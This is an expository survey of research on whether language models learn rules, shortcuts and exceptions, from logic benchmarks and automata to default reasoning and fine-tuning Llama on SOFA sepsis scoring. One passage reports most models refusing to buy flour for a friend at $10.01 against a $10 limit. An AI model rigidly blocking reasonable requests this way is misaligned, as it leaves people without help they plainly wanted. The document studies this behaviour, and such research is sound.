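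Part of the explanation is that the number of rules in a problem gives away information about the answer. In this kind of logic, an extra rule can make new conclusions provable but never removes an old one, so a query is more likely to be true when there are more rules. Among rules-first problems with 38 rules, 49.9% of the queries were true. With 80 rules, 92.7% were. A program that only counted rules would do well on the larger problems without any deduction. (Exceptions break this pattern, since the added fact that a patient is on dialysis withdraws a kidney score of 0.)

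To test whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rules-first data, in which half of the queries were true at every rule count up to 80. At depth 6, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced problems, so it had been relying partly on the count. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% at depth 6 on the labels-first test, compared with 57.3% for the original model. That is still 26 points below its score on balanced problems, and other shortcuts presumably account for much of the difference.

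Zhang and colleagues identified two more cues, the number of facts and the average number of premises per rule. The data needed to remove several cues at once grows quickly. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the same answer, balancing them means discarding all but a fraction 2(1 − p), so the experimenter must generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. In their example, 90.8% of the problems with 15 facts have a true query, so balancing them requires about 5 times as much data. Also fixing the average number of premises per rule raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Adding the exact number of rules raises them to 99.1% and 56. They conclude that removing all such features from a training set is infeasible.

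Exposing the problem takes much less work. Testing BERT on problems from the other generator revealed its failure before anyone had identified the shortcut, because the number of rules predicts the answer somewhat differently in the two sets of problems. Experimenters can vary how test cases are generated even when they cannot list every rival explanation in advance.

### Six rules of proof

SimpleLogic involves only one form of inference, from an if-then rule and its premises to the conclusion, and BERT did not write out proofs. PrOntoQA-OOD, a 2023 dataset from Saparov and colleagues, requires written proofs and covers six deduction rules. Four take a single short step, such as concluding "A" from "A and B". The other two need a temporary assumption. In a proof by cases, the model starts from "A or B", derives C first assuming A and then assuming B, and concludes C. In a proof by contradiction,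 it assumes the claim is false and derives a contradiction.

The "OOD" in this name stands for "out of demonstration". The dataset lets a tester put worked examples of some kinds of proof in the prompt and then ask for other kinds, including proofs that combine several rules.

*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) used the dataset to compare 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 100 questions per rule. The questions contain invented words. For instance, the model must prove that Wren is transparent, given that sterpuses are transparent and that Wren is a sterpus. Every model scored above 95% on the three rules that build "and" and "or" statements or take "and" statements apart. Proofs with temporary assumptions were much harder. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced no correct proof by contradiction, and a Stable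 LM model with 1.6 billion parameters got 22% right.

Hsiao and Dutta infer that each kind of proof requires a minimum model size, about 1.1 billion parameters for proof by cases and 1.6 billion for proof by contradiction. But in their own results, an OpenELM model with only 270 million parameters got 41% of the proofs by cases right before any fine-tuning, while a GPT-2 model with 762 million got none. These families differ in training data and design as well as size, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

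Fine-tuning gave uneven results too. The researchers trained six of the smallest models on examples of all six rules. On the four short rules, every model exceeded 90% without any examples in the prompt. On proof by cases, one model rose from 41% to 66%, another fell from 30% to 4%, and a third fell from 19% to 0%. The third model also scored 0% on proof by contradiction, yet its average over the six rules would still be above 60%, so an average can hide complete failure on individual rules.

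These numbers show that some deduction rules are harder to learn than others even in-distribution. They don't measure a generalisation gap, because the fine-tuning examples covered the same six rules as the questions. When a model fails on a held-out rule, the tester needs to know whether models of that size can learn the rule from examples.

### Counting instead of stepping

A network can also get every ordinary test case right with a procedure that works only over a limited range. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this in automata, simple machines whose next state depends only on the current state and the next input:

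q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q is the state, σ the input and δ the rule. For example, pressing a light switch flips its state, and doing nothing leaves it unchanged. The obvious way to find the final state is to process the inputs one at a time. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of inputs, so it can't use a separate layer for each step. It can instead count all the presses of the light switch at once and check whether the total is odd.

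Liu and colleagues call any such parallel method a shortcut, even if it is correct. Counting presses, for example, would give the right answer for every sequence if a network did it perfectly. It becomes a shortcut in the usual sense if the network has learned to tell odd totals from even ones only for totals that were common in training.

The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks could not have done this by memorizing sequences, because they were trained on at most a million of the at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible ones.

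For the light switch, each training input was a press with probability 0.5. A sequence of 100 inputs then has about 50 presses, and the chance of 80 or more is below one in a billion. When the researchers changed the probability of a press, accuracy fell on sequences whose number of presses had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. The switch worked the same way in all these tests, and the ID score had not predicted either drop.

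An older kind of network, which processes its inputs one at a time, stayed at 100% in all of these tests. So did a transformer that the researchers trained to write down the state after every input and to rely mainly on recent text. Because the last state is written down, each new step is a small, familiar problem, however long the sequence becomes. This is a good argument for training a model on written inference chains, as Staniek and colleagues did for the SOFA score, but it assumes that the model computes each step from the previous one.

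### Written steps under changes of task, length and format

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (This is not the Zhao group that ran the 40-digit addition experiments.) A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. The researchers trained models from scratch on short strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. A problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer.

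On familiar pairs of operations, the models got 100% of the chains exactly right. The researchers then trained on "rotate, shift", "shift, rotate" and "shift, shift" and tested on "rotate, rotate". The model got the intermediate string right every time but the final answer only 0.01% of the time. Rotating ABCD by 13 places gives NOPQ, and rotating again gives ABCD. After correctly writing NOPQ, the model tended to apply a shift, as it had in training, and answer OPQN.

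A model trained only on "rotate, shift" and tested on "shift, rotate" got every answer right but no intermediate strings. It wrote the steps for the order it was trained on, and its answers were still correct because ABCD becomes OPQN in either order. Checking only the answers would have wrongly suggested perfect generalisation, as would checking only the intermediate steps in the "rotate, rotate" test. When the researchers added a third operation for which order does matter, training on one order and testing on the other gave 0% accuracy for both steps and answers.

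The "rotate, rotate" test is fair because the training data show rotation in both positions. Some of the other failures are less informative. In the most extreme condition, the models trained only on "rotate, rotate" and had to perform "shift, shift". Their training data didn't show what "shift" does, so no learner could have succeeded. The same applies to a test with letters that never occurred in training, since a model trained from scratch has no other information about the alphabet.

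The length test has a similar weakness, because the models had never seen a sign that length could vary. Models trained on strings of four letters scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, often because they added or dropped letters to reach four. Results improved when the researchers packed the training text so that the models saw a range of lengths.

For the format test, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the query at rates of 5% to 30%. Errors rose steadily with the rate, and changes to the letters and operations caused more errors than changes to the surrounding text. Even a model that had learned the rule would be likely to make some of these errors, because a query with a missing letter or operation lacks information needed for the answer.

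The researchers explain all three kinds of failure by the distance between training and test data, and they support this with a theorem. In simplified form it reads

test error ≤ training error + 2B·Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible loss on one problem and Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the two distributions differ. The theorem sets a ceiling on the error and does not predict that the error will be high. If the training and test sets have no problems in common, Δ is 1 and the ceiling is at least 2B, which is more than the loss can ever be. A model that had learned the rule would make no errors at any distance. The experiments, rather than the theorem, provide the evidence that these models had not learned it.

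Models also closed the gap quickly, learning the unseen operations after further training in which only 0.015% of the data contained them. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on having seen similar patterns. The result could also mean that the original data left the task ambiguous and a few examples settled it. A related test supports Zhao and colleagues' reading, since further training on new arrangements of familiar letters helped only with strings that differed from the new examples by one or two edits.

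In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about an early version of the study, Goedecke objected that a network of about 600,000 parameters reveals little about large models. The 2026 revision partly addresses this by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, all of which show similar declines. With 30% of the symbols disturbed, the two fine-tuned models fell from 100% to almost zero. But they had been fine-tuned on the same narrow data, so the result is better evidence about that kind of fine-tuning than about what the original models could do.

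Goedecke also argues that carrying out a fixed series of letter operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course. This is a reasonable objection to the word "reasoning" in the study's title, but it matters less for whether a model applies a learned rule, since calculating a SOFA score is also a fixed series of operations. He adds that people also reason badly outside their own field, which may be true but does not reduce the measured gap.

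### Why a model that can express the rule picks a shortcut

BERT had room for the correct rule and learned something else. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer an explanation. They consider an idealised learner that looks at all the rules consistent with its training data and picks the one with the shortest description. If the correct rule takes K bits to describe and the learner sees n random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

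ID error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is below 0.7% with 99% probability. This guarantee holds even if the learner has picked a shorter rule that only matches the correct one on the training data. The two rules may disagree on other data, in which case the preference for short descriptions has led the learner to the wrong rule.

Yang and colleagues tested this on nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of every number. They trained the same small network in two ways. The standard version writes all its steps in one growing text and can use any part of it. The other, a recursive language model, opens a fresh text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back. The researchers prove that a standard transformer can imitate the recursive model with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant-factor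 increase in parameters, so the standard version can express the right rule.

In one experiment, the researchers asked models for the last digit of z⁴ + y. The value of z comes from a nested calculation, so it appears earlier in the text. In training, the researchers always chose y so that the answer equaled z. For example, if z is 3 and y is 2, the sum is 81 + 2 = 83, and the last digit is 3. A model can get this answer by doing the calculation or by copying z. For the test, the researchers drew new values of y without this constraint. If y is now 5, the sum is 86 and the right answer is 6, but a model that copies z still writes 3.

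The standard model scored 100% on new problems of the kind it was trained on. On the 300 test problems with a new y, it scored 7.0% and answered z on 92.7%. The recursive model scored 87.3% on those problems. Its input for the final sum includes only the last digit of z⁴, which is 1 whether z is 1, 3, 7 or 9, so it can't copy z from that input.

In another experiment, the model had to say whether a number was even. During training, the right answer always matched whether the answer stood at an odd or even position in the text. When the researchers reversed this match, the standard model was right only 9.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question. A score that far below chance means the model was consistently following the position cue, and a tester who reported only "low accuracy" would have missed this.

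Yang and colleagues also prove that if such a model has found a rule for the full text that is shorter than any rule using the subproblem alone, it must get at least one subproblem from its own training data wrong when that subproblem appears by itself. This suggests a check for other tasks. For the SOFA score, one could give the model only the kidney measurements and therapy, then compare its answer with the kidney score it writes for the full record. A difference would be a warning sign, although the unfamiliar format could also cause it.

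The two models also performed differently on calculations longer than those in their training data, which had up to 595 tokens. A token here is a single number, function name or punctuation mark.

| Length relative to the training limit | Standard model | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
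| Over 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The standard model's accuracy fell to about a quarter before the calculations were 50% longer than in training. It also fell as calculations became more deeply nested, though more gradually, while the recursive model's accuracy stayed high.

The recursive model's advantage depends on the researchers having specified where each subproblem begins and which text is relevant to it. In a real task, someone would have to know this in advance. The theoretical guarantee also covers only subproblems that occurred in training. In the longest calculations, some subproblems were longer than any the model had seen, and when the researchers left those cases out, its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.0%. The networks were small, with six layers and about 10 million parameters, and the researchers had deliberately put the shortcuts in the data. The experiments show that a model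 will take an easy shortcut when the data contain one, but they don't measure how often ordinary training data contain such shortcuts.

### Large models and olympiad proofs

Results from small networks trained on narrow data can't establish what the strongest current models can deduce. György and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that newer models often succeed where earlier ones were reported to fail, but doubted that the improvements were fundamental because people kept finding new failures of the same kind.

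Tests of large models on longer problems are also hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed above a certain level of complexity. A model that has to write out hundreds of moves may run out of space or lose track of an early move even though it has learned the rule. It may solve the same puzzle if it can write and run a program. To distinguish these failures from a failure to learn the rule, a tester can check each step given the one before, or allow tools and see whether accuracy still collapses.

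Mathematics provides strong evidence that AI can produce long, correct deductions. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof, which solved three of the four, writes its proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before.

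The problems were new, so AlphaProof is unlikely to have copied its proofs from training data. This counts against the broadest "mirage" claim, that written reasoning only reproduces familiar chains and fails on anything new. The evidence is indirect because AlphaProof searches through many possible steps and Lean rejects the invalid ones, whereas the small models in the letter experiments wrote a single chain without any check.

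However, the proofs do not measure a generalisation gap. The two systems left two olympiad problems unsolved, but there is no in-distribution score to compare that result with. A finished proof is correct regardless of how many faulty drafts came before it, so it can't be used to estimate how often a single attempt fails. That error rate matters for a model that scores patients, which usually has one attempt and no proof checker.

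Formal deduction tasks also differ from tests of invented exceptions in where the rules come from. The rules of logic are the same throughout mathematics, and a model is trained on many texts that use them before anyone asks it for a new proof. An exception that experimenters have invented does not follow from anything else the model has learned, so a model that fails to learn it from the fine-tuning examples cannot deduce it.

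## How language models learn and apply exceptions

A model that has learned an exception applies it to the right cases and the ordinary rule to all others. A model can fail by ignoring the exception and drawing the usual conclusion, or by applying the exception too widely, to cases that only resemble the exceptional ones. It can also memorise the exceptional cases in its training data but fail to apply the exception to new cases of the same kind.

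For example, the rule could be that birds fly, and the exception that penguins do not. The table shows what a correct model and three faulty ones would output if the training examples included emperor penguins but no rockhopper penguins.

| Bird | Correct | Ignores the exception | Extends it to all black-and-white seabirds | Has memorised the penguins in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | flies | flies | flies | flies |
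| Emperor penguin | does not fly | flies | does not fly | does not fly |
| Rockhopper penguin | does not fly | flies | does not fly | flies |
| Puffin | flies | flies | does not fly | flies |

Robins are enough to test the rule that birds fly, but testing the exception for penguins requires both a rockhopper penguin and a puffin, which looks like a penguin but can fly. Existing tests rarely include all three kinds of case. *LOGicalThought* (2025), which studies statements of the form "rule unless exception", notes that benchmarks tend to contain exceptions only implicitly and in isolation. According to *ArgGYM* (2026), tests and training tasks for reasoning with exceptions are much less developed than those for mathematics, code and deductive logic.

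### Conclusions that a new premise withdraws

Exceptions also require a kind of inference that classical deduction does not allow. From "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies, and, as in the SimpleLogic problems, no further premise can change that. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, state it as

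if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

where Γ is a set of premises, Δ is any set of extra premises, φ is the conclusion and ⊢ means "entails". Adding "Tweety is a penguin" and "no penguin flies" makes the premises contradictory, but "Tweety flies" still follows from them.

People who say "birds fly" usually mean something weaker than "all birds fly". If they know only that Tweety is a bird, they conclude that Tweety flies, but they withdraw that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. This is called non-monotonic reasoning. When two rules such as "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" conflict, the rule about the narrower category takes precedence. Kirkpatrick and Sterken call this the Penguin Principle.

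Adding the exception to the premise, as in the dialysis rule, restores monotonicity, but then we can't conclude that Tweety flies without first establishing that Tweety is not a penguin. A default rule lets us assume this until there is evidence to the contrary, just as a program that scores patients treats a patient as not on dialysis when the record doesn't mention it.

### Do models withdraw the conclusion?

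An early test used generics, general statements such as "birds fly" that tolerate exceptions. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked seven open models whether a generic was true. If a model agreed, they added a sentence such as "Penguins don't fly" and asked again. People generally still accept that birds fly, whereas a classical reasoner would now reject the statement.

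Agreement fell significantly for all seven models. It fell to zero for four models on abstract items such as "Birds have property P". Giving up the generic is the classical response under the definition in the study's introduction, although the abstract describes this behaviour as in line with human non-monotonic reasoning.

The control conditions make even that reading doubtful. Agreement also fell after supporting examples ("Owls fly") and irrelevant ones ("Lions have manes"). With irrelevant examples, five models agreed with fewer than 20% of the abstract generics that they had to accept. Much of the drop after exceptions may therefore have come from adding a sentence, whatever its content, and asking again.

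Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when the researchers used nonsense words ("Zarpies live in the ocean"), so the models were not just recalling facts about animals. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of the better models by 11 percentage points on average, although it raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o by 17 points.

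A model can score well on default reasoning and still misunderstand generics such as "birds fly". The researchers also asked whether conclusions such as "Tweety flies" followed deductively from a generic. They don't, because generics allow exceptions. For the simplest pattern, the average model accepted the default conclusion 81% of the time but rejected the claim that it followed deductively only 25% of the time. Many models may have been reading "birds fly" as "all birds fly", which gives the right default conclusion unless the bird is known to be an exception, such as a penguin.

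More recent models can fail badly when the exception arrives later in a conversation. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine models general rules about invented things, asked whether a conclusion held, and then added facts one at a time. A program computed the correct answer after each addition. In the default-reasoning task, when a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model changed its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time, compared with about 97% correct when the new fact supported the conclusion.

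GPT-5-mini often recognised exceptions without applying them, labelling 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but giving the right revised answer only 20% of the time. Extended reasoning before each answer almost eliminated the problem for Qwen3-32B, cutting the difference between supporting and defeating facts from 67 percentage points to less than one. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, so reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. Question order can also affect the result, as one Gemma 4 model showed no difference until the researchers reversed their two questions, and then showed a difference of 26 percentage points.

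Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether models apply exceptions too widely. In one task, categories were arranged in a tree, and an exception in one branch should not have affected its sibling branches. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the irrelevant updates, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. GPT-5.1 therefore mostly erred by keeping conclusions it should have withdrawn, but Llama-3.1-8B also withdrew many it should have kept.

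### RULEBREAKERS and rigid rule use

In the tests above, the prompt states the exception. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, instead tested whether models use background knowledge to stop a rule from producing an absurd conclusion. They built their items from two rules of classical logic:

- Disjunctive syllogism: P or Q; not Q; therefore P.
- Modus tollens: if P, then Q; not Q; therefore not P.

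Suppose Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany, and she is not in Germany. By disjunctive syllogism, she is in Stockholm. If Sweden replaces Germany in both premises, the same rule still leads to the conclusion that Anne is in Stockholm, even though Stockholm is in Sweden and she is not. People who know where Stockholm is tend to reject this conclusion. Chan and colleagues call the Swedish version a rulebreaker and the German one a non-rulebreaker.

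One modus tollens rulebreaker has the premises "If Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm" and "Anne is in Stockholm". Applying the rule gives the conclusion that Anne is not in Sweden. Other items replace countries and cities with categories and their members, such as brass instruments and the trumpet. The dataset has 12,800 rulebreakers, each paired with a non-rulebreaker that differs only in the country or category.

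The researchers tested seven models on every item, using ten phrasings of each. They first removed 20 cities that at least one model could not place in the right country. A model gets a pair right only if it rejects the rulebreaker's conclusion and accepts the other conclusion, so random guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Rulebreakers | Non-rulebreakers | Both in a pair |
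|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 | 86.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 49.7 | 100.0 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3 | 91.0 | 47.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 38.2 | 89.6 | 29.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 21.1 | 99.7 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.1 | 100.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.1 | 100.0 | 7.1 |

GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B accepted every valid conclusion in the ordinary items and nearly every absurd conclusion in the rulebreakers. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that models apply logical rules too rigidly. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since Gemma-2-27B was the most confident of the seven models about which country each city was in. The six open models were also slightly less confident when they wrongly accepted a rulebreaker than when they rightly accepted an ordinary item, so the background fact had some influence even when it didn't change the answer.

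Prompts that asked for common sense helped only partly. The most effective prompt for GPT-4o, which also presented the second premise as a fact, raised its paired accuracy from 15% to 32%. Telling Llama-3-8B to consider factual knowledge and whether a logical rule should apply made it reject more conclusions on both rulebreakers and ordinary items. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 84% on rulebreakers but fell from 86% to 68% on ordinary items.

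Whether accepting a rulebreaker is an error depends on the question. Several phrasings asked whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, and by classical logic they do. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) treats similar behaviour as a strength, because the best models it tested correctly judged whether arguments were valid, regardless of whether the conclusions were believable. Rulebreakers also differ from exceptions such as penguins, because Anne's premises cannot all be true if Stockholm is in Sweden, whereas "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" are compatible. The dataset shows that models often fail to let a relevant fact block a rule, but it does not test whether they can learn an exception.

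The preference for formal rules has persisted in newer models. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on inferences where formal logic and ordinary usage disagree. For example, standard formal systems derive "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie" from "You are obliged to tell the truth". Reasoning models usually gave the formal answer. When asked to answer as people naturally would, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still gave the formal answer about half the time. The researchers based the everyday answers on work in logic and linguistics and did not survey people on the individual items.

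Fine-tuning can make models apply rules less rigidly. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 13 models with 303 people on workplace policies and everyday instructions. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake says not to pay more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. Most models refused to buy the flour, but 92% of people said they would buy it. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 people's answers and explanations for a single scenario, and repeated this for four others. Before training, the model's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 43 percentage points. Afterwards, the average difference was 16 points on the scenario used in training and 24 points on scenarios the model had not trained on.

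DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned models had become more lenient everywhere and concluded that they had not. This is good evidence that training on exceptions in one setting can affect decisions in another. But the target was the share of people who would make an exception, which set no definite boundary between exceptional and ordinary cases, so the result can't show how precisely a model learns one.

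### How a network stores answers that break the rule

A model can get both the rule and its training exceptions right by memorising the exceptions one by one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how this might work by planting wrong answers in the training data of small transformers. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a wrong sum. For instance, 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. Every digit of a planted answer differed from the correct one, so the network could not get it by adding.

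The second task required two steps. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a network had to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. The researchers replaced some of the correct answers with the names of random people.

The networks learned the rule first. Early in training, the addition network gave the correct sums even for the examples with planted errors, although it had never seen those correct sums. It switched to the planted answers only later. By the end, both networks reproduced nearly all the planted errors and still answered nearly all new problems correctly.

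Du and colleagues examined the networks' intermediate layers to find out whether the rule was still operating on the memorised examples. In the addition network's second-to-last layer, they could read off the correct first digit of the sum for about 50% of these examples and the planted first digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The network was still working towards the correct sum, but overrode it at the end.

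The researchers then tested what the memorised answers depended on by removing information about the intermediate person, Drew in the example, from the network's internal state during the two-step task. This made the memorised answers substantially less probable, though the reduction was smaller than for correct answers to new questions. The memorised answers therefore depended partly on the same computation as the rule, even though the network could have linked the whole question directly to the planted name without using Drew.

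The researchers also disabled attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Disabling the heads most important for the rule damaged memorised answers less than it damaged ordinary reasoning. This suggests that the network had spread each memory over several parts of the input and the intermediate results. If it had stored each planted answer under a single exact key, losing part of the key should have destroyed the memory.

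In the last intervention, Du and colleagues located the override in the addition network. They took the activity of individual units from a stage of training before memorisation and inserted it into the finished network's later layers. The planted answers largely disappeared, while accuracy on new sums was 100%. One unit was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, its activity had fallen from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, which helped the network produce the planted answer, 6108. The network had kept the general pattern and made a small local change for that one sum.

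A language model might handle exceptions similarly, by computing the usual answer and then overriding it for particular cases. If the override covered only memorised cases, the model would show the pattern in the last column of the bird table, failing only on new members of the exceptional category.

The analogy is limited because planted errors, unlike penguins, share no features that a model could use to recognise new cases. The wrong answer to 3536 + 4028 gives no information about the answer to 3537 + 4028, so a network can only memorise it. A closer parallel would be to add 1 to the answer whenever the first number ends in 7, so that 1237 + 4321 gives 5559. *Reason to Rote* doesn't show whether a network would memorise those sums or learn the condition and apply it to new numbers. Its networks were also small, had no pretraining and wrote no intermediate steps, whereas a model that writes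 out its reasoning can state the exception before applying it.

### Which new cases should the exception cover?

Before researchers can score a held-out test of an exception, they must decide which cases the exception covers, and the training examples may not settle this. A model that has learned that emperor and king penguins don't fly could extend the exception to all penguins, all large seabirds or all birds of the far south. A training example of a flying albatross, which is a large southern seabird, would rule out the last two. Ostriches don't fly either, but nothing about penguins implies this, so a model that gets ostriches right must have learned about them elsewhere.

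The test must then include cases where the exception applies and cases where it does not, just as the dialysis test had to include patients on chemotherapy. For example, if diagnosis codes from one disease class trigger the exception, a new code from that class should trigger it too, but a code from a neighbouring class should not.

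## Teaching a model clinical scoring rules and checking each step

Clinical scores are well suited to testing rule learning, because a program can check every intermediate result the model writes against the value calculated from the patient's measurements. Staniek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to work step by step through the SOFA score, which they used to predict sepsis, and SAPS-II, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital. They also trained it on SOFA scores with exceptions taken from the medical literature. They tested all three tasks in-distribution, on new patients from the same hospital.

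### From measurements to a written chain

The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a hospital in Boston. The researchers used 131 clinical variables, including blood pressures, laboratory results and drug doses, plus each patient's age and gender. They divided the stays into two-day windows, and the model must predict the second day from the first.

A program turns the first day's data into text. For the 75-year-old man whose SOFA score rises from 5 to 9, the text starts with his age and sex, followed by a long list of timed readings. One entry is a diastolic blood pressure of 49 at time −22.37, or 22.37 hours before the end of that day. After the list, the text includes a note that his doctors suspect an infection and the question of whether he will be septic the next day.

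The correct answer is a template filled in with the patient's numbers. It begins with the day's worst value for each measurement, some of which have to be calculated. For example, the researchers had to work out mean arterial pressure from systolic and diastolic readings. The usual formula is (systolic + 2 · diastolic) / 3, so the man's first pair of readings, 105 and 49, gives 67.7. His lowest value that day was 55.3. The program also adds up his urine output to get 1,095 ml, and divides an oxygen pressure of 100 by an oxygen fraction of 0.5 to get 200. After the six organ scores and their total, the template repeats the process for the second day. It ends with the increase of 4 points and the conclusion that he will develop sepsis.

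The researchers fine-tuned the model on 15,000 of these texts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + B·A

where B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Training adjusts A and B to make each successive piece of the correct chain more probable. One run took 60 hours on a single graphics processor.

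The researchers tested the model on 3,000 first-day records from other patients. It had to write the whole chain itself, including forecasts for the second day.

### Marking the step and marking the value

A chain can go wrong because the model misapplies a rule or because it applies the rule correctly to a wrong number. Staniek and colleagues use separate metrics for the two. Derivation correctness measures whether a conclusion follows from the premises the model wrote. Value correctness compares each written number with the one computed from the patient's real measurements.

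On the second day, the man produced only 150 ml of urine, so his kidney score was 4. The table shows how the two metrics would mark four possible answers, assuming the model forecasts his creatinine correctly.

| The model's forecast and kidney score | Derivation of the score | Value of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ml, so 4 points | correct | correct |
| 1,000 ml, so 0 points | correct | wrong |
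| 1,000 ml, so 4 points | wrong | correct |
| 150 ml, so 0 points | wrong | wrong |

The second answer follows validly from a bad forecast. It would make the total 5 instead of 9, so the model would miss the sepsis. The third answer is right by luck, but it would get full credit on a test that marked only the score.

A model could also get credit for derivation without applying the rules. If it forecast no change, it could copy the first day's measurements and scores, and the scores would still follow from the measurements. The researchers therefore added a metric called forced derivation correctness. They give the model the correct chain up to the last measurement for an organ, here the 150 ml of urine and the creatinine of 0.4, and let it continue from there.

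A program marks the output by searching for keywords, extracting the numbers and accepting any within 5% of the target. For a platelet count of 310, it accepts anything from about 295 to 325. SOFA totals are whole numbers, so a target below 20 has to be matched exactly.

Staniek and colleagues argue that derivation correctness also measures faithfulness, or whether the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer. Ordinary derivation correctness is weak evidence of this, because the model could in principle take both the measurement and the score directly from the patient's record. Forced derivation on the second day is much better evidence, because the record contains no second-day measurements. The fine-tuned model's forced score for the kidneys was 1.000, although only 13% of its own urine forecasts were within 5% of the real amount. It could not have achieved this without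 using the measurements the researchers supplied.

### Results on the published SOFA rules

The table gives derivation correctness for the first day. The comparison models received only the one-shot prompt. Me-LLaMA is Llama with extra training on medical texts, and the DeepSeek model is a Llama model trained to write out its reasoning.

| Score | Fine-tuned Llama 8B | One-shot Llama 8B | One-shot Llama 70B | One-shot Me-LLaMA 8B | One-shot DeepSeek 8B |
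|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.803 | 0.520 | 0.288 |
| Circulation | 0.998 | 0.516 | 0.696 | 0.258 | 0.338 |
| Lungs | 0.995 | 0.561 | 0.302 | 0.404 | 0.279 |
| Clotting | 0.966 | 0.599 | 0.763 | 0.511 | 0.381 |
| Liver | 0.993 | 0.537 | 0.864 | 0.601 | 0.336 |
| Kidneys | 1.000 | 0.537 | 0.730 | 0.396 | 0.256 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.893 | 0.777 | 0.165 |

The fine-tuned model probably learned the clotting rule, even though its result for clotting, 0.966, was its lowest. It copied the platelet count correctly in 99.7% of records and gave the right clotting score in 99.9%, so nearly all of its derivations should have been valid too. The marking may be the cause, for instance how the program treats missing platelet counts.

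The models differ more widely in value correctness. The fine-tuned model got the first-day total right for 97.9% of patients, compared with 23.6% for the one-shot 70B model and 11.1% for the one-shot 8B model. The 70B model usually added its six organ scores correctly, but one wrong organ score normally makes the total wrong.

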